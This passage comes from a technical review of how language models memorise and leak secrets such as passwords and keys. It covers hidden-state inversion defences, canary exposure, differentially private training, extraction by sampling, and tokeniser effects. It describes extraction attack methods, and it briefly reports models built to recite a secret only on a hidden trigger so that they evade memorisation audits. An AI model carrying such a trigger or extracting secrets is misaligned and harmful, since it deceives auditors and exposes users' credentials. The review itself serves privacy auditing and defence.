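### Protecting hidden states

Politis and Pappas tested several ways to protect hidden states by altering them before they leave the user's machine. The table combines results from separate experiments with different attacks and texts, so it can't be used to rank the protections.

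| Protection | Tokens still recovered | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing each state with a decoy from earlier text | 83–91% | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by 27–32% |
| Adding heavy random noise | 10–55% | Protects dialogue least |
| Keeping only the largest tenth of the numbers | 18–26% | Recovery increased as training went on |
| Compressing 768 numbers to between 64 and 256 | 19–69% | Fails most in early layers |
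| Projecting onto 64 random directions | Under 1% | Largely prevents the model from learning |

The decoy method shows that a protection can look effective and still fail for password-like strings. It cut the recovery of whole 32-token passages to at most 1.5%, and of names to between 48% and 66%. But the attacker still recovered 94% to 96.5% of the numbers exactly, almost as many as without the protection.

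The random projection result is also weak because the attacker did not know about the projection. In the compression test, the attacker knew how the states had been compressed and recovered up to 69% of the tokens, even though most of the numbers were gone. Light noise gave almost no protection, changing average recovery by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues tested four defences on larger models: rounding, randomly dropping numbers, adding noise to the input vectors, and adding noise designed to give a mathematical privacy guarantee. None prevented inversion completely. The attack that doesn't need the model's weights remained effective unless the defence badly damaged the model's answers.

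For stored caches, Yi and colleagues propose encryption instead of shuffling. Their system, VeilKV, also checks that nobody has altered the data and ties the private part of each user's cache to that user and request. It restores the vectors exactly, so the model's answers don't change, but protecting a cache took 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on the length of the text, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak.

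This kind of encryption protects hidden states while they are stored or sent between machines the user trusts. It doesn't help in split inference when the server is the attacker, because the server has to decrypt the states to run its layers. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's exact words and should have the legal duties that come with them. For the web shop, that would mean deleting a support ticket's stored states along with the ticket.

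## Canaries and exposure: measuring whether a model has memorised a random string

A password can also leak from a model's weights if the training data contained it. A tester can then examine only the model's predictions, which may be good because the model memorised that particular string or only because it learned what such strings look like. To distinguish the two, researchers plant a random string, called a canary, in the training data and check whether the model assigns it a higher probability than other strings they could have planted instead.

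### Why a low perplexity is not enough

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Adding up the surprisals of all the tokens in a string *x* gives its log-perplexity, which measures in bits how much the string surprises the model:

$$\mathrm{Px}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

A low perplexity does not show that a model has seen a string before, because perplexity also depends on how predictable the string is as English. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that any decent model of English assigns a lower perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the latter was in its training data.

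Carlini and colleagues therefore compare a planted sentence with others in the same format. They choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and pick the digits at random. They add the completed sentence to the training data, train the model as usual and then compute the log-perplexity of all one billion possible versions. Because the digits are random, the planted number is no more likely than any other to have a low log-perplexity unless the model learned it in training.

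In one experiment, the planted number had a log-perplexity of 14.6 bits. The next most likely number, which differed from it by one digit, had 18.6 bits, so the model assigned the planted number about 15 times as high a probability.

### From rank to exposure

The rank of a canary is its place in the list of all candidates, where rank 1 is the string that surprises the model least. If *R* is the set of candidates, the exposure of a canary is

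$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

For nine digits, *R* has a billion members and log₂ |*R*| is 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 19.9 bits. A typical number that nobody planted would rank near the middle, at about 500 million, and have an exposure of about 1 bit.

Exposure is closely related to how much the model reduces the number of guesses an attacker needs. Finding a nine-digit number without the model takes half a billion guesses on average, while working down the model's list takes as many guesses as the canary's rank. The logarithm of the first number divided by the second is the exposure minus 1. Carlini and colleagues left out the 1 to simplify the formula, which is why an unplanted string typically scores 1 rather than 0.

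An unplanted string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that its exposure reaches *e* bits is 2⁻ᵉ. Half of such strings score at least 1 and a quarter score at least 2. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) gives the average as 1.44 but recommends using the median, because a few strings that score high by chance pull the average up. An exposure of 2 or 3 for a single canary is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but an exposure of 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in a million.

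When there are too many candidates to score them all, Carlini and colleagues score a sample and fit a curve to the results. The resulting estimates can be slightly above the true maximum, as with an estimate of 31 bits for a nine-digit number.

### Early experiments

Carlini and colleagues worked mostly with LSTMs, a type of network common before today's language models. They trained one with about 600,000 weights on five megabytes of financial news plus a single sentence containing a social security number. When they gave the model the start of that sentence and the first two to four digits, it completed the number.

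The model was too small to hold a copy of its training text. After the researchers rounded each weight to 8 bits, the weights took up about 0.6 megabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for the compressed text. They could still extract a planted canary from the rounded model.

Memorisation began before overtraining, so overtraining was not the cause either. A model is overtrained when its predictions keep improving on the training text but get worse on new text. In a run on a tenth of the news articles, a canary's exposure was 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In another run, on so little text that the model soon became overtrained, exposure peaked after ten passes, when the model was best at predicting new text. Stopping early therefore doesn't prevent memorisation unless the developer accepts a worse model. Neither dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network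 during training, nor weight decay, which penalises large weights, prevented memorisation, though both are common remedies for overtraining.

Real secrets might behave differently from planted ones, so the researchers used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had published during an investigation. They trained a separate model on the emails of each employee who had sent a credit card or social security number. They extracted three of ten such numbers, with estimated exposures of 52, 48 and 32 bits. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36 bits.

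Their largest test used Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were short sequences of random words. A canary that occurred once among a billion sequences had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10, far too low for extraction. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that appeared four times in its training data.

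Canaries also let a developer compare training methods before any real secret is at risk. Carlini and colleagues trained two models of English with different settings to almost the same accuracy. Nine copies of a canary in the training data were enough for it to be extracted from one model, while the other memorised it much less.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training was the only method that eliminated the problem in these experiments. Training is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. To achieve this, developers limit how far each example can move the weights and add random noise to every update.

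The table shows some of Carlini and colleagues' results for a nine-digit canary. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Training | ε | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary | No limit | 1.17 | 31.0 |

An ε of a billion gives no practical privacy guarantee, yet the canary's exposure was only 2.8, which about one in seven unplanted strings would reach by chance. A little noise was evidently enough to stop the model from memorising this canary. That model's test loss was 8% higher than with ordinary training, and private training took 10 to 100 times as long. Each result comes from a single canary, so the differences among the private models may be due to chance.

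Google has since trained a one-billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (*VaultGemma*, 2025). Its developers took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation, although Google's other Gemma models showed some on the same test. Private training greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma scored 11 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and its developers judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

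The guarantee covers one sequence at a time, so it is weaker for text that occurs in several sequences. An ε of 2 allows a factor of about 7 for one copy, but five copies allow a factor of up to 22,000. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma model twice its size and 10.7% for a Llama model of similar size. In one case, it produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, when given the first half. The second half has 80 bits, too many to guess, so this is strong evidence that a privately trained model can reproduce a password-like string that occurs often enough.

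Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common names. Two of the answers matched real people. The researchers do not count this as reliable evidence of memorisation, because without access to the training data they could not check whether it contained those details.

Differential privacy also protects a secret only as far as the secret is hard to guess in the first place. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that an attacker who may submit *m* guesses succeeds with a probability of at most τ, for any τ up to one half, if the min-entropy of the secret satisfies

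$$H_\infty \ge \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}$$

This inequality is for the strict form of differential privacy, without the tiny allowance. For an ε of 2, ten guesses and a 1% chance of success, the threshold on the right-hand side is 12.9 bits. A random sixteen-character key, with about 95 bits, easily qualifies, and a random four-digit PIN, with 13.3, just qualifies. The passwords of Yahoo users, at about 6.5 bits, do not. No training method could change that, because an attacker can open nearly 2% of those accounts with ten guesses and no model. If the secret occurs in five training examples, the threshold can rise to 24.4 bits, and the PIN no longer qualifies.

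Developers can also use private training when fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared several defences on Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. In the smallest model, private training protected names better than the other defences, but in a larger one it protected them less well than a method that teaches a model to prefer some responses over others. Even the most effective defences reduced direct leaks of names by only about 40%.

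### The same score can mean different things

The highest possible exposure is log₂ |*R*|, so a score means little without the size of the candidate set. The table shows what an exposure of 13 bits would mean for several kinds of canary.

| Canary | Candidates | Maximum exposure | Rank at 13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address with 100 variants | 101 | 6.7 bits | Impossible |
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 |
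| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 29.9 | About 122,000 |
| Sixteen-digit card number | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | About 1.2 trillion |
| Eight random words | About 10⁴³ | 144 | About 3 × 10³⁹ |

Two of the Enron social security numbers had an exposure of 13. This is strong evidence that the model had learned something about them, but an attacker would still have had to try more than 100,000 numbers that the model rated as more likely. For a four-digit code, nearly the same exposure means that the model rates the correct code as the most likely.

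*Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) uses the small set in the first row, comparing each planted network identifier with 100 variants of the same format. With so few candidates, about one unplanted identifier in a hundred would reach the maximum exposure by chance. The test can still detect memorisation across many canaries, but it can't show whether an attacker could find one of them among all possible addresses.

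### From a high rank to an extracted secret

Rank 1 means that the model assigns no other candidate a higher probability, but the model may still almost never write the string. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the planted number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0. Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most likely next token, a user who typed "The random number is" would never see the canary. If the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the number might take up to about 25,000 attempts to appear, because its log-perplexity was 14.6 bits.

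Carlini and colleagues extracted such canaries with a search guided by the model's probabilities. With about a billion candidates, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31. Exposure therefore predicts well whether an attacker who can see the probabilities and knows the format can extract a canary, but not whether an ordinary chatbot user can.

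Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measure what a persistent user could obtain. The usual test gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding produces the rest. They instead compute the probability *q* that a single random attempt produces the rest exactly. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

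$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

In one example, greedy decoding failed because the model ranked a single token of the passage second, but each random sample had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole passage. With fourteen samples, the chance of getting it at least once is over 90%. An attacker who can check a secret elsewhere, for example by trying to log in, loses little by needing several attempts.

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, while unlimited random attempts could extract up to 9.0%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.1% and 16.1%. The choice of test can also change which model leaks more. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling.

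With enough attempts, a model could also produce a passage by luck. Hayes and colleagues checked this on emails the model had not seen. After 500,000 attempts per passage, 4.4% of the training passages were at least 90% likely to have appeared, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. Luck therefore explains little of the result for 50-token passages. It would explain much more for popular passwords, which are only a few tokens long.

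A model can also come close to a secret without producing it. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted how many of the last ten tokens in each training passage differed from the model's top prediction, given the correct tokens before them. For Pythia 6.9B, the count was zero in 10.5% of passages, and one or two in about 19%. To recover passages with one or two mismatches, they compared the model's probabilities with those of a much smaller model and favoured tokens with unusually high probability under the larger model. This recovered 9.1% of passages with one mismatch and 0.2% of those with two.

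Chen and Shokri describe all the passages with at least one wrong token, nearly 90% of the total, as partially memorised. That is too broad, because a model's first choice is often right in text it has never seen. Exposure compares a planted string with candidates that were not planted. Chen and Shokri's count has no such comparison, so it can't separate memorisation from ordinary prediction. Counting correct tokens is more informative for a random key. A model that correctly predicts ten of a key's eleven random tokens has almost certainly memorised part of the key, even though the result would not work as a login.

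A model can also score low despite having memorised a secret. Che and colleagues built models that recite a secret when given a special trigger. The standard tests did not detect this because they examine only how the model predicts the secret in its original context. Building such a model requires control over its training, so a dishonest developer could do it to pass an audit, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

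### Canaries and real secrets

Exposure works because the tester knows every string that could have been planted and made them all equally likely. Neither is true of a password that a person chose. Suppose a tester ranks marta84 against all 78 billion strings of seven lowercase letters and digits. A model that has only learned that people combine first names with two digits might rank it in the top million, which would give it an exposure of more than 16 bits even though the model has not memorised it.

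*Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) addresses the same difficulty in models that predict where a person will go next. People's journeys are private, but they also follow the habits that the model is supposed to learn. Kouam and colleagues therefore compare each journey with plausible ones by people with similar habits. The resulting scores for individual journeys did not correlate with ordinary exposure. Tests with real leaked passwords need some correction of this kind. A comparable test for marta84 would rank it against other first names followed by two digits, weighted by how common each combination is.

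Even a machine-generated secret may behave differently from a canary. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to plant very unusual strings to estimate the worst case and ordinary-looking ones to estimate the average case. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses canaries as varied as passages written by a language model, a pair of rare tokens repeated thirty times, and descriptions of people with randomly generated personal details. How fast a model memorises a canary depends partly on the kind of string, so a result for one design may not apply to another.

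Exposure also depends on the text around the secret, as Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues found in experiments at OpenAI (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026). They fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and responses, where the model can read the input but learns to predict only the response. Every canary had a random code in its response. The input also showed the code in some training runs, an encoded version in others, and a blacked-out version in the rest. The researchers then hid the code and measured its exposure.

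| Code in the training input | Bank customers' questions (maximum 13.3 bits) | Screenshots (maximum 14.3 bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Below 1.2 after 64 copies | 1.4 after 128 copies |
| Encoded | Mostly in between | In between up to 16 copies, then near the maximum |
| Blacked out | 13.3 by 16 copies | 14.3 by 4 copies |

These are median exposures for GPT-OSS-20B, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images. When the code was visible, the models learned to copy it and did not associate it with the rest of the input. When the researchers replaced it with a different code, the text model copied the new one every time and the image model did so 91% of the time. When the code was blacked out, the models could predict it only by memorising it.

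The number of copies predicted exposure poorly, even when the input was the same. Canaries that occurred four times in the bank questions had a median exposure of 3.4 when all the canaries had four copies, but reached the maximum when other canaries occurred more often. Exposure also depended on when the copies appeared in training. With updates of constant size, median exposure was 3.7 for eight copies near the start and 13.3 for eight near the end. When the updates shrank during training, as is common, the order reversed, with 8.8 for early copies and 1.3 for late ones. A developer who plants canaries only at the end of such a run could therefore wrongly conclude that the model memorises very little.

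Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their synthetic codes do not show how likely a real private record is to leak, but their results suggest a risk for a web shop that fine-tunes a model on its support chats. If a customer types a password and the agent's reply repeats it, the model can learn to copy it from the message. If a privacy filter removes the password from the message but misses it in the reply, the model has to memorise it to predict the reply, so an incomplete clean-up could be worse than none. A password that appears only in the customer's message isn't necessarily safe. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* tested Llama models on personal details that occurred only in the inputs, and the models still leaked names.

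## Why models memorise some random strings faster than others

Two canaries can occur equally often in the training data and still have very different exposures. The strings themselves may explain part of the difference. In experiments with random letters, models needed fewer repetitions to memorise strings that are harder to guess, which would put access keys at greater risk. Other work appears to show the opposite, that models remember predictable text best. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the studies define entropy and memorisation.

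### Guessing first, then memorising

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained Pythia, Phi and Llama-2 models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters on strings of random letters. They drew each letter independently from an alphabet of 2 to 26 letters, and each letter was a separate token. They trained each model on the same string up to 100 times and counted how many letters it predicted correctly, given the correct letters before them.

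Most of the models first learned which letters the string contained. They stopped giving any probability to other tokens and spread their predictions over the alphabet, so their accuracy rose to that of a random guess and stalled. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B reached this point after about eight passes. The models learned which letter came next at each position only after this first phase, and their accuracy then climbed towards 100%. Llama-2 13B skipped the first phase because it could work out the alphabet from about 100 letters of the string without any training.

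In the guessing phase, models do better on strings with small alphabets, because a random guess is right half the time with two letters but only one time in 26 with the full alphabet. The order reversed in the memorising phase, when the models finished the strings drawn from 13 or 26 letters first. Pythia-1B got 99% of a 26-letter-alphabet string right after 29 passes, but neither it nor Phi-2.7B had finished the strings drawn from two or four letters after 100 passes.

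The table shows how strings of 1,024 letters differ. All the figures follow from the size of the alphabet.

| Letters in alphabet | Entropy per letter | Right by guessing | Entropy of whole string | Preceding letters needed to tell 1,024 positions apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bits | 50% | 1,024 bits | At least 10 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 25% | 2,048 | At least 5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 14% | 2,875 | At least 4 |
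| 13 | 3.7 | 8% | 3,789 | At least 3 |
| 26 | 4.7 | 4% | 4,813 | At least 3 |

The models therefore stored the higher-entropy string sooner, although it held nearly five times as much information. Low-entropy strings are the easiest to compress, so Speicher and colleagues conclude that models do not store strings by compressing them. To check whether the number of different letters mattered rather than the entropy, they drew strings from all 26 letters but made "a" common enough for the entropy to match that of a smaller alphabet. They saw almost the same pattern.

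The last column of the table suggests that a model may identify its position in a string from the few letters just before it. In a string made from only two letters of the alphabet, any short run occurs many times, followed by different letters, whereas in a string that uses all 26, three letters are usually enough to identify the position. After 30 or more passes, Pythia-1B could predict nearly every letter of a 26-letter string from a short run of preceding letters, as long as the text before the run had the same mix of letters. But when Speicher and colleagues built strings in which short runs were better predictors, the models memorised them no faster, so this explanation is incomplete.

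*Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), also found that models sometimes memorised random token sequences faster than natural language. It proposes that speed depends on how many earlier tokens a model must combine to identify the right continuation, and on where those tokens are. This measure predicted the order of memorisation in artificial data, but changing it in natural text made no detectable difference. The thesis supports only part of the earlier result, because natural and random text differ in much more than entropy.

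### From 1,024 letters to a password

Speicher and colleagues infer that the strings that are hardest to guess, such as cryptographic keys, are most at risk of being memorised. But they compared entropy levels using strings of 1,024 tokens, about 90 times as long as the average hard password in Seputis and colleagues' tests. Even their shortest strings had 16 tokens, more than most passwords have.

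Short strings should be easier to memorise. In the experiments, a longer string was harder only if the extra letters were new random draws. Repeating a short string to make a long one did not change the difficulty, nor did cutting a long string into pieces. Difficulty depended on entropy and the total number of independently drawn tokens. If this applies to keys, then once a model has seen a few keys from the same shop, the difficulty of memorising shop_9TqXw2vLb7Rm4HsC comes almost entirely from the sixteen random characters rather than the fixed prefix.

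Entropy may also matter less in short strings. If models use the preceding letters to locate their position in the string, four letters could be enough in a 16-letter string drawn from a two-letter alphabet, and one with a 26-letter alphabet. The difference is then three letters, compared with seven or more in long strings.

The training was also unusual, because few passwords occur dozens of times in a row with no other text in between. When Speicher and colleagues mixed the random strings into Wikipedia text, the models went through the same two phases but took longer. After memorising 15 other random strings, Pythia-1B needed only 8 passes to memorise a new one instead of 29, although it gradually forgot the old ones. Training on code that contains many keys in the same format might also help a model memorise new keys faster, though each key would be repeated far less often.

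The two phases also affect how testers should measure memorisation. The models memorised letters in random order, so a test that requires an unbroken run of correct tokens can miss a string that a model has half memorised. Counting correct tokens, as Chen and Shokri did, would catch such a string but would also treat correct guesses as memorisation, especially in low-entropy strings.

### Predictable text and memorised text

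Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, seem to contradict the experiments on random letters. They gave models 100 tokens from a passage in the models' training data and had them write the next 50. They then measured the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the output into the original. The distance is 0 for a perfect copy and 50 when almost nothing matches.

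Huang and colleagues pooled all the passages with the same distance *d* and calculated the entropy of the tokens in each pool:

$$H_d = -\sum_{x} p_d(x)\,\log_2 p_d(x)$$

Here *p*<sub>*d*</sub>(*x*) is token *x*'s share of the pool. For OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model with public training data, the fitted line rises from 3.7 bits at a distance of 0 to 10.8 bits at a distance of 50, with a correlation of 0.945. Several other models gave similar results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, presents this as evidence that models memorise simpler, lower-entropy data more easily.

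The correlation is not specific to memorisation. Huang and colleagues found it again, at 0.965, on test questions published too late to be in OLMo-2's training data. In one of these cases, the model came within two edits of the right answer by writing rows of zeros. A model can predict repetitive text well without having seen it, so edit distance combines guessing with memorising, which the random-letter experiments distinguish.

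Pool size also affects the result. Models reproduce few passages exactly, and the pool of perfect copies from OLMo-2 had only about 1,000 distinct tokens, which limits its entropy to 10 bits. When Huang and colleagues reduced the whole sample to a few hundred passages, the fitted entropy at a distance of 0 fell to about −6 bits, which is impossible because entropy cannot be negative. They therefore recommend using at least 1,500 passages. Duplicates could lower the measured entropy further. If a model has memorised a software licence that occurs in thousands of files, random sampling may pick several copies, and the pool of perfect matches will contain the same words repeatedly.

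Two other measures in the same study point the other way:

| Measure | Model | Correlation with edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the pool | OLMo-2 7B | 0.945 |
| Entropy as a share of the maximum for that many distinct tokens | OLMo-2 7B | −0.906 |
| Size after compression with zlib | OLMo-2 7B | −0.264 |
| Size after compression with zlib | OpenLlama-7B | −0.692 |

The second row means that well-reproduced passages used fewer distinct tokens, and used them more evenly. Zlib is a file-compression program that takes the order of the text into account. It found the passages that models reproduced best slightly harder to compress, contrary to what the study's title suggests.

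The two studies do not really conflict. Speicher and colleagues fixed the number of repetitions and measured how fast a model learned a single string. Huang and colleagues examined already trained models and did not control for how often each passage had occurred in training. They measured entropy across a whole pool of passages, and they say it cannot predict how well a model has memorised any one of them. Álvarez Lucendo sees a tension between the findings and concludes that entropy alone is an incomplete predictor, which seems right for both studies.

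### How tokenisers split keys

Chen and colleagues apply the relation between entropy and edit distance to keys and passwords in program code. They argue that tokenisers make some random strings unusually easy to memorise, and call this "gibberish bias".

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a list of tokens by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in sample text. A random key therefore breaks mostly into single characters, with an occasional longer piece such as "cut". Chen and colleagues tested every pair of 76 characters on two tokenisers for code models and found that pairs of lowercase letters and pairs of capitals tended to form a single token. Some tokens are therefore much more common in keys than others, which lowers the entropy.

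To connect this with memorisation, Chen and colleagues tested OLMo-1B, a smaller model from the same family, on 240,000 passages from its training data. The model reproduced 847 of them perfectly, fewer than four in a thousand. Chen and colleagues read these and labelled 102 as random-looking secrets.

| Text | Distinct tokens | Entropy per character | Entropy per token | Share of maximum per token |
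|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 memorised secrets | 1,047 | 6.09 bits | 8.08 bits | 81% |
| 745 other memorised passages | 2,897 | 4.97 | 7.33 | 64% |
| All text except the secrets | 47,945 | 4.74 | 11.18 | 72% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the first and last rows that the secrets should be easier to memorise than an average piece of ordinary text. The secrets have more entropy per character but less per token, and models process text as tokens.

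This comparison is unfair because the model had memorised every secret but very little of the other text. The middle row is a better match because it also contains only passages the model reproduced perfectly. There are about seven times as many of these passages as secrets, and they have even less entropy per token. Low entropy per token is therefore a feature of everything the model reproduced perfectly, not only the secrets.

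Sample size also accounts for part of the gap. The secrets contain only 1,047 distinct tokens, so their entropy could not exceed 10.03 bits. At 50 tokens per passage, they contain at most 5,100 tokens in total, while the other text contains roughly 11 million. A sample of 102 ordinary passages would also score below the other text's 11.18 bits, and comparing the secrets with such a sample would have shown how much of the gap remains at equal sample size. As a share of their respective maximums, the secrets' entropy is higher than that of the other text.

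A random key has the same source entropy however it is tokenised. The sixteen random characters of shop_9TqXw2vLb7Rm4HsC have 95 bits, so if they form eleven tokens, each token carries an average of about 8.7 bits, not far from the 8.08 in the table. A model cannot predict any of those bits unless it has memorised the key. Ordinary text has 11.18 bits per token only if the order of the tokens is ignored, and language models are good at using that order. For example, few tokens are likely to follow "thank you for your".

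The 102 random-looking strings made up 12% of the perfectly reproduced passages, but they probably make up much less than 12% of the training data, which includes books, web pages and scientific papers. If so, the model reproduced them more often than average. The reason could be their tokens, or that the same strings occurred many times. To find out, Chen and colleagues would have needed to count the copies and label the random strings that the model failed to reproduce. They also picked out the secrets by eye, so some of the strings may be file identifiers or encoded data instead of working keys.

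Chen and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers adopt larger token lists. They built three tokenisers, with 39,367, 62,280 and 93,987 tokens. The secrets had 76% as much entropy per token as other text with the smallest list and 75% with the largest. The difference is small, and they did not train models with these tokenisers.

*How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers* (2021) trained models to memorise random labels attached to texts. One type of model learned about 87% of the labels with a list of 611 tokens and more than 98% with a list of 18,336. The trend held when the number of parameters stayed roughly the same. A larger token list can therefore help a model memorise, but the labels in this experiment were attached to ordinary text, which a larger list shortens much more than it shortens random strings.

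### How much a model can hold

A model also has limited room for memorised text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit with random data, which a model can predict only by memorising it. They trained small models on *N* sequences of *S* tokens, with each token drawn evenly from a list of *V*. The amount memorised is the information in the data minus what the trained model still finds surprising:

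$$M = N S \log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Px}(x_i)$$

In experiments with random sequences, most sequences had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so each contained 704 bits. The models memorised small collections completely. With larger collections, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the parameters at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

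At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 450 megabytes, enough for about 38 million random sixteen-character keys if it stored nothing else. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also call their measurements a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters.

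Real training data far exceeds this capacity. Meta trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token, too little to memorise the average sentence. Morris and colleagues also tested models trained on web text with all duplicates removed. When the collection was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than unseen passages, so every success came from general patterns in language.

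A model can't complete a random key from general knowledge, so a key that occurs once in a huge collection should be safe on average, but the average is a poor guide to unusual text. Álvarez Lucendo reports that Morris and colleagues found that models memorised passages with rare tokens disproportionately. A sequence of Japanese words, the most distinctive of 260,000 training samples, had the third-highest memorisation score, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. A key's tokens are mostly common ones in an unusual order, so this result may not extend to keys.

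### Copies and real credentials

Researchers disagree about whether a model can memorise a string it has seen only once. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts continued training Pythia models with chosen sequences added to the data, and found that verbatim memorisation required substantial repetition. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* calls highly complex sequences that occur only once "the most vulnerable class of data". Some of these sequences seem forgotten at one stage of training, but the model can reproduce them later without having seen them again, so a test at a single point could miss them.

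How well a model memorises a string also depends on the size of the whole training collection. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without planted book passages, biographies and test questions. The risk of memorisation depended on how often the planted text occurred relative to the size of the collection. They give the example of a password that appears once, which a model memorises better if the collection is smaller.

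Some researchers recommend diluting sensitive text with more data and placing it early in training, so that the model has time to forget it. Early placement may not suit fine-tuning, where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that early copies can leave much higher exposure than late ones.

Real credentials get into training data mainly because programmers carelessly write keys and passwords into their code and publish it on sites such as GitHub, where developers collect training data for code models. Developers also train general language models on some of the same material. In Huang and colleagues' sample of OLMo-1B's training data, about 18% of the passages were code and about 18% were pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

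Code models can output credentials from their training data. Chen and colleagues cite *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), which prompted code-completion tools with text from public GitHub files and concluded that they can memorise credentials written into code. They also cite *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, which studies the step at which a model chooses each token. The same key often occurs in many versions of a file, so repetition could explain many leaks without any special property of random strings. To show that keys leak more readily than ordinary code, a study would have to compare the two when both are repeated equally often.

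### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to remove credentials from the data before training. This works best for keys with a fixed format, which a simple search can find. A made-up password such as mossyKettle83 has no fixed format, so a filter would probably miss it unless a label such as "password" appeared next to it.

Neither Speicher and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested filtering. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest that a filter that misses some copies within a training example can make memorisation worse.

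There is better evidence for deduplication. Álvarez Lucendo cites work by Lee and colleagues in which removing near-identical training examples substantially reduced verbatim memorisation. Removing only exact copies is not enough, according to *Beyond the Black Box*, because models can also piece together a passage from several similar versions. These results concern text in general. Deduplicating whole files would not remove a key pasted into twenty otherwise different files, so the model would still see it twenty times.

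Speicher and colleagues suggest making a model forget real keys by training it on newly generated fake ones in the same format. They did not test this on real keys, but their models forgot old random strings as they memorised new ones. The same training also made the models memorise later strings faster, so any real key that entered the data afterwards could be at greater risk.

Chen and colleagues propose two changes to the tokeniser but report no test of either. One is to delete tokens that occur mainly in random strings. Their method for finding these tokens seems to be reversed, since it selects tokens that are common in ordinary code and rare in secrets. One of their two examples of a token that belongs to no normal programming language is a space followed by two vertical bars, but C, Java and JavaScript use two vertical bars to mean "or".

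The other proposal is to split secrets into single characters, as some models already do with numbers. Chen and colleagues argue that models memorise low-entropy token sequences more easily. By that reasoning, splitting should make secrets easier to memorise, because it would lower their entropy per token from 8.08 bits to 6.09. The experiments with random letters support the proposal better, because models took longer to memorise strings with more independent tokens and less entropy in each, and splitting a key into characters has both effects. The split would have to be made before training, because a model that has already memorised a key would still have it in its weights, even if it were converted to work character by character with the technique Chen and colleagues point to.

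## Leaked passwords as test data: telling a leak from a guess

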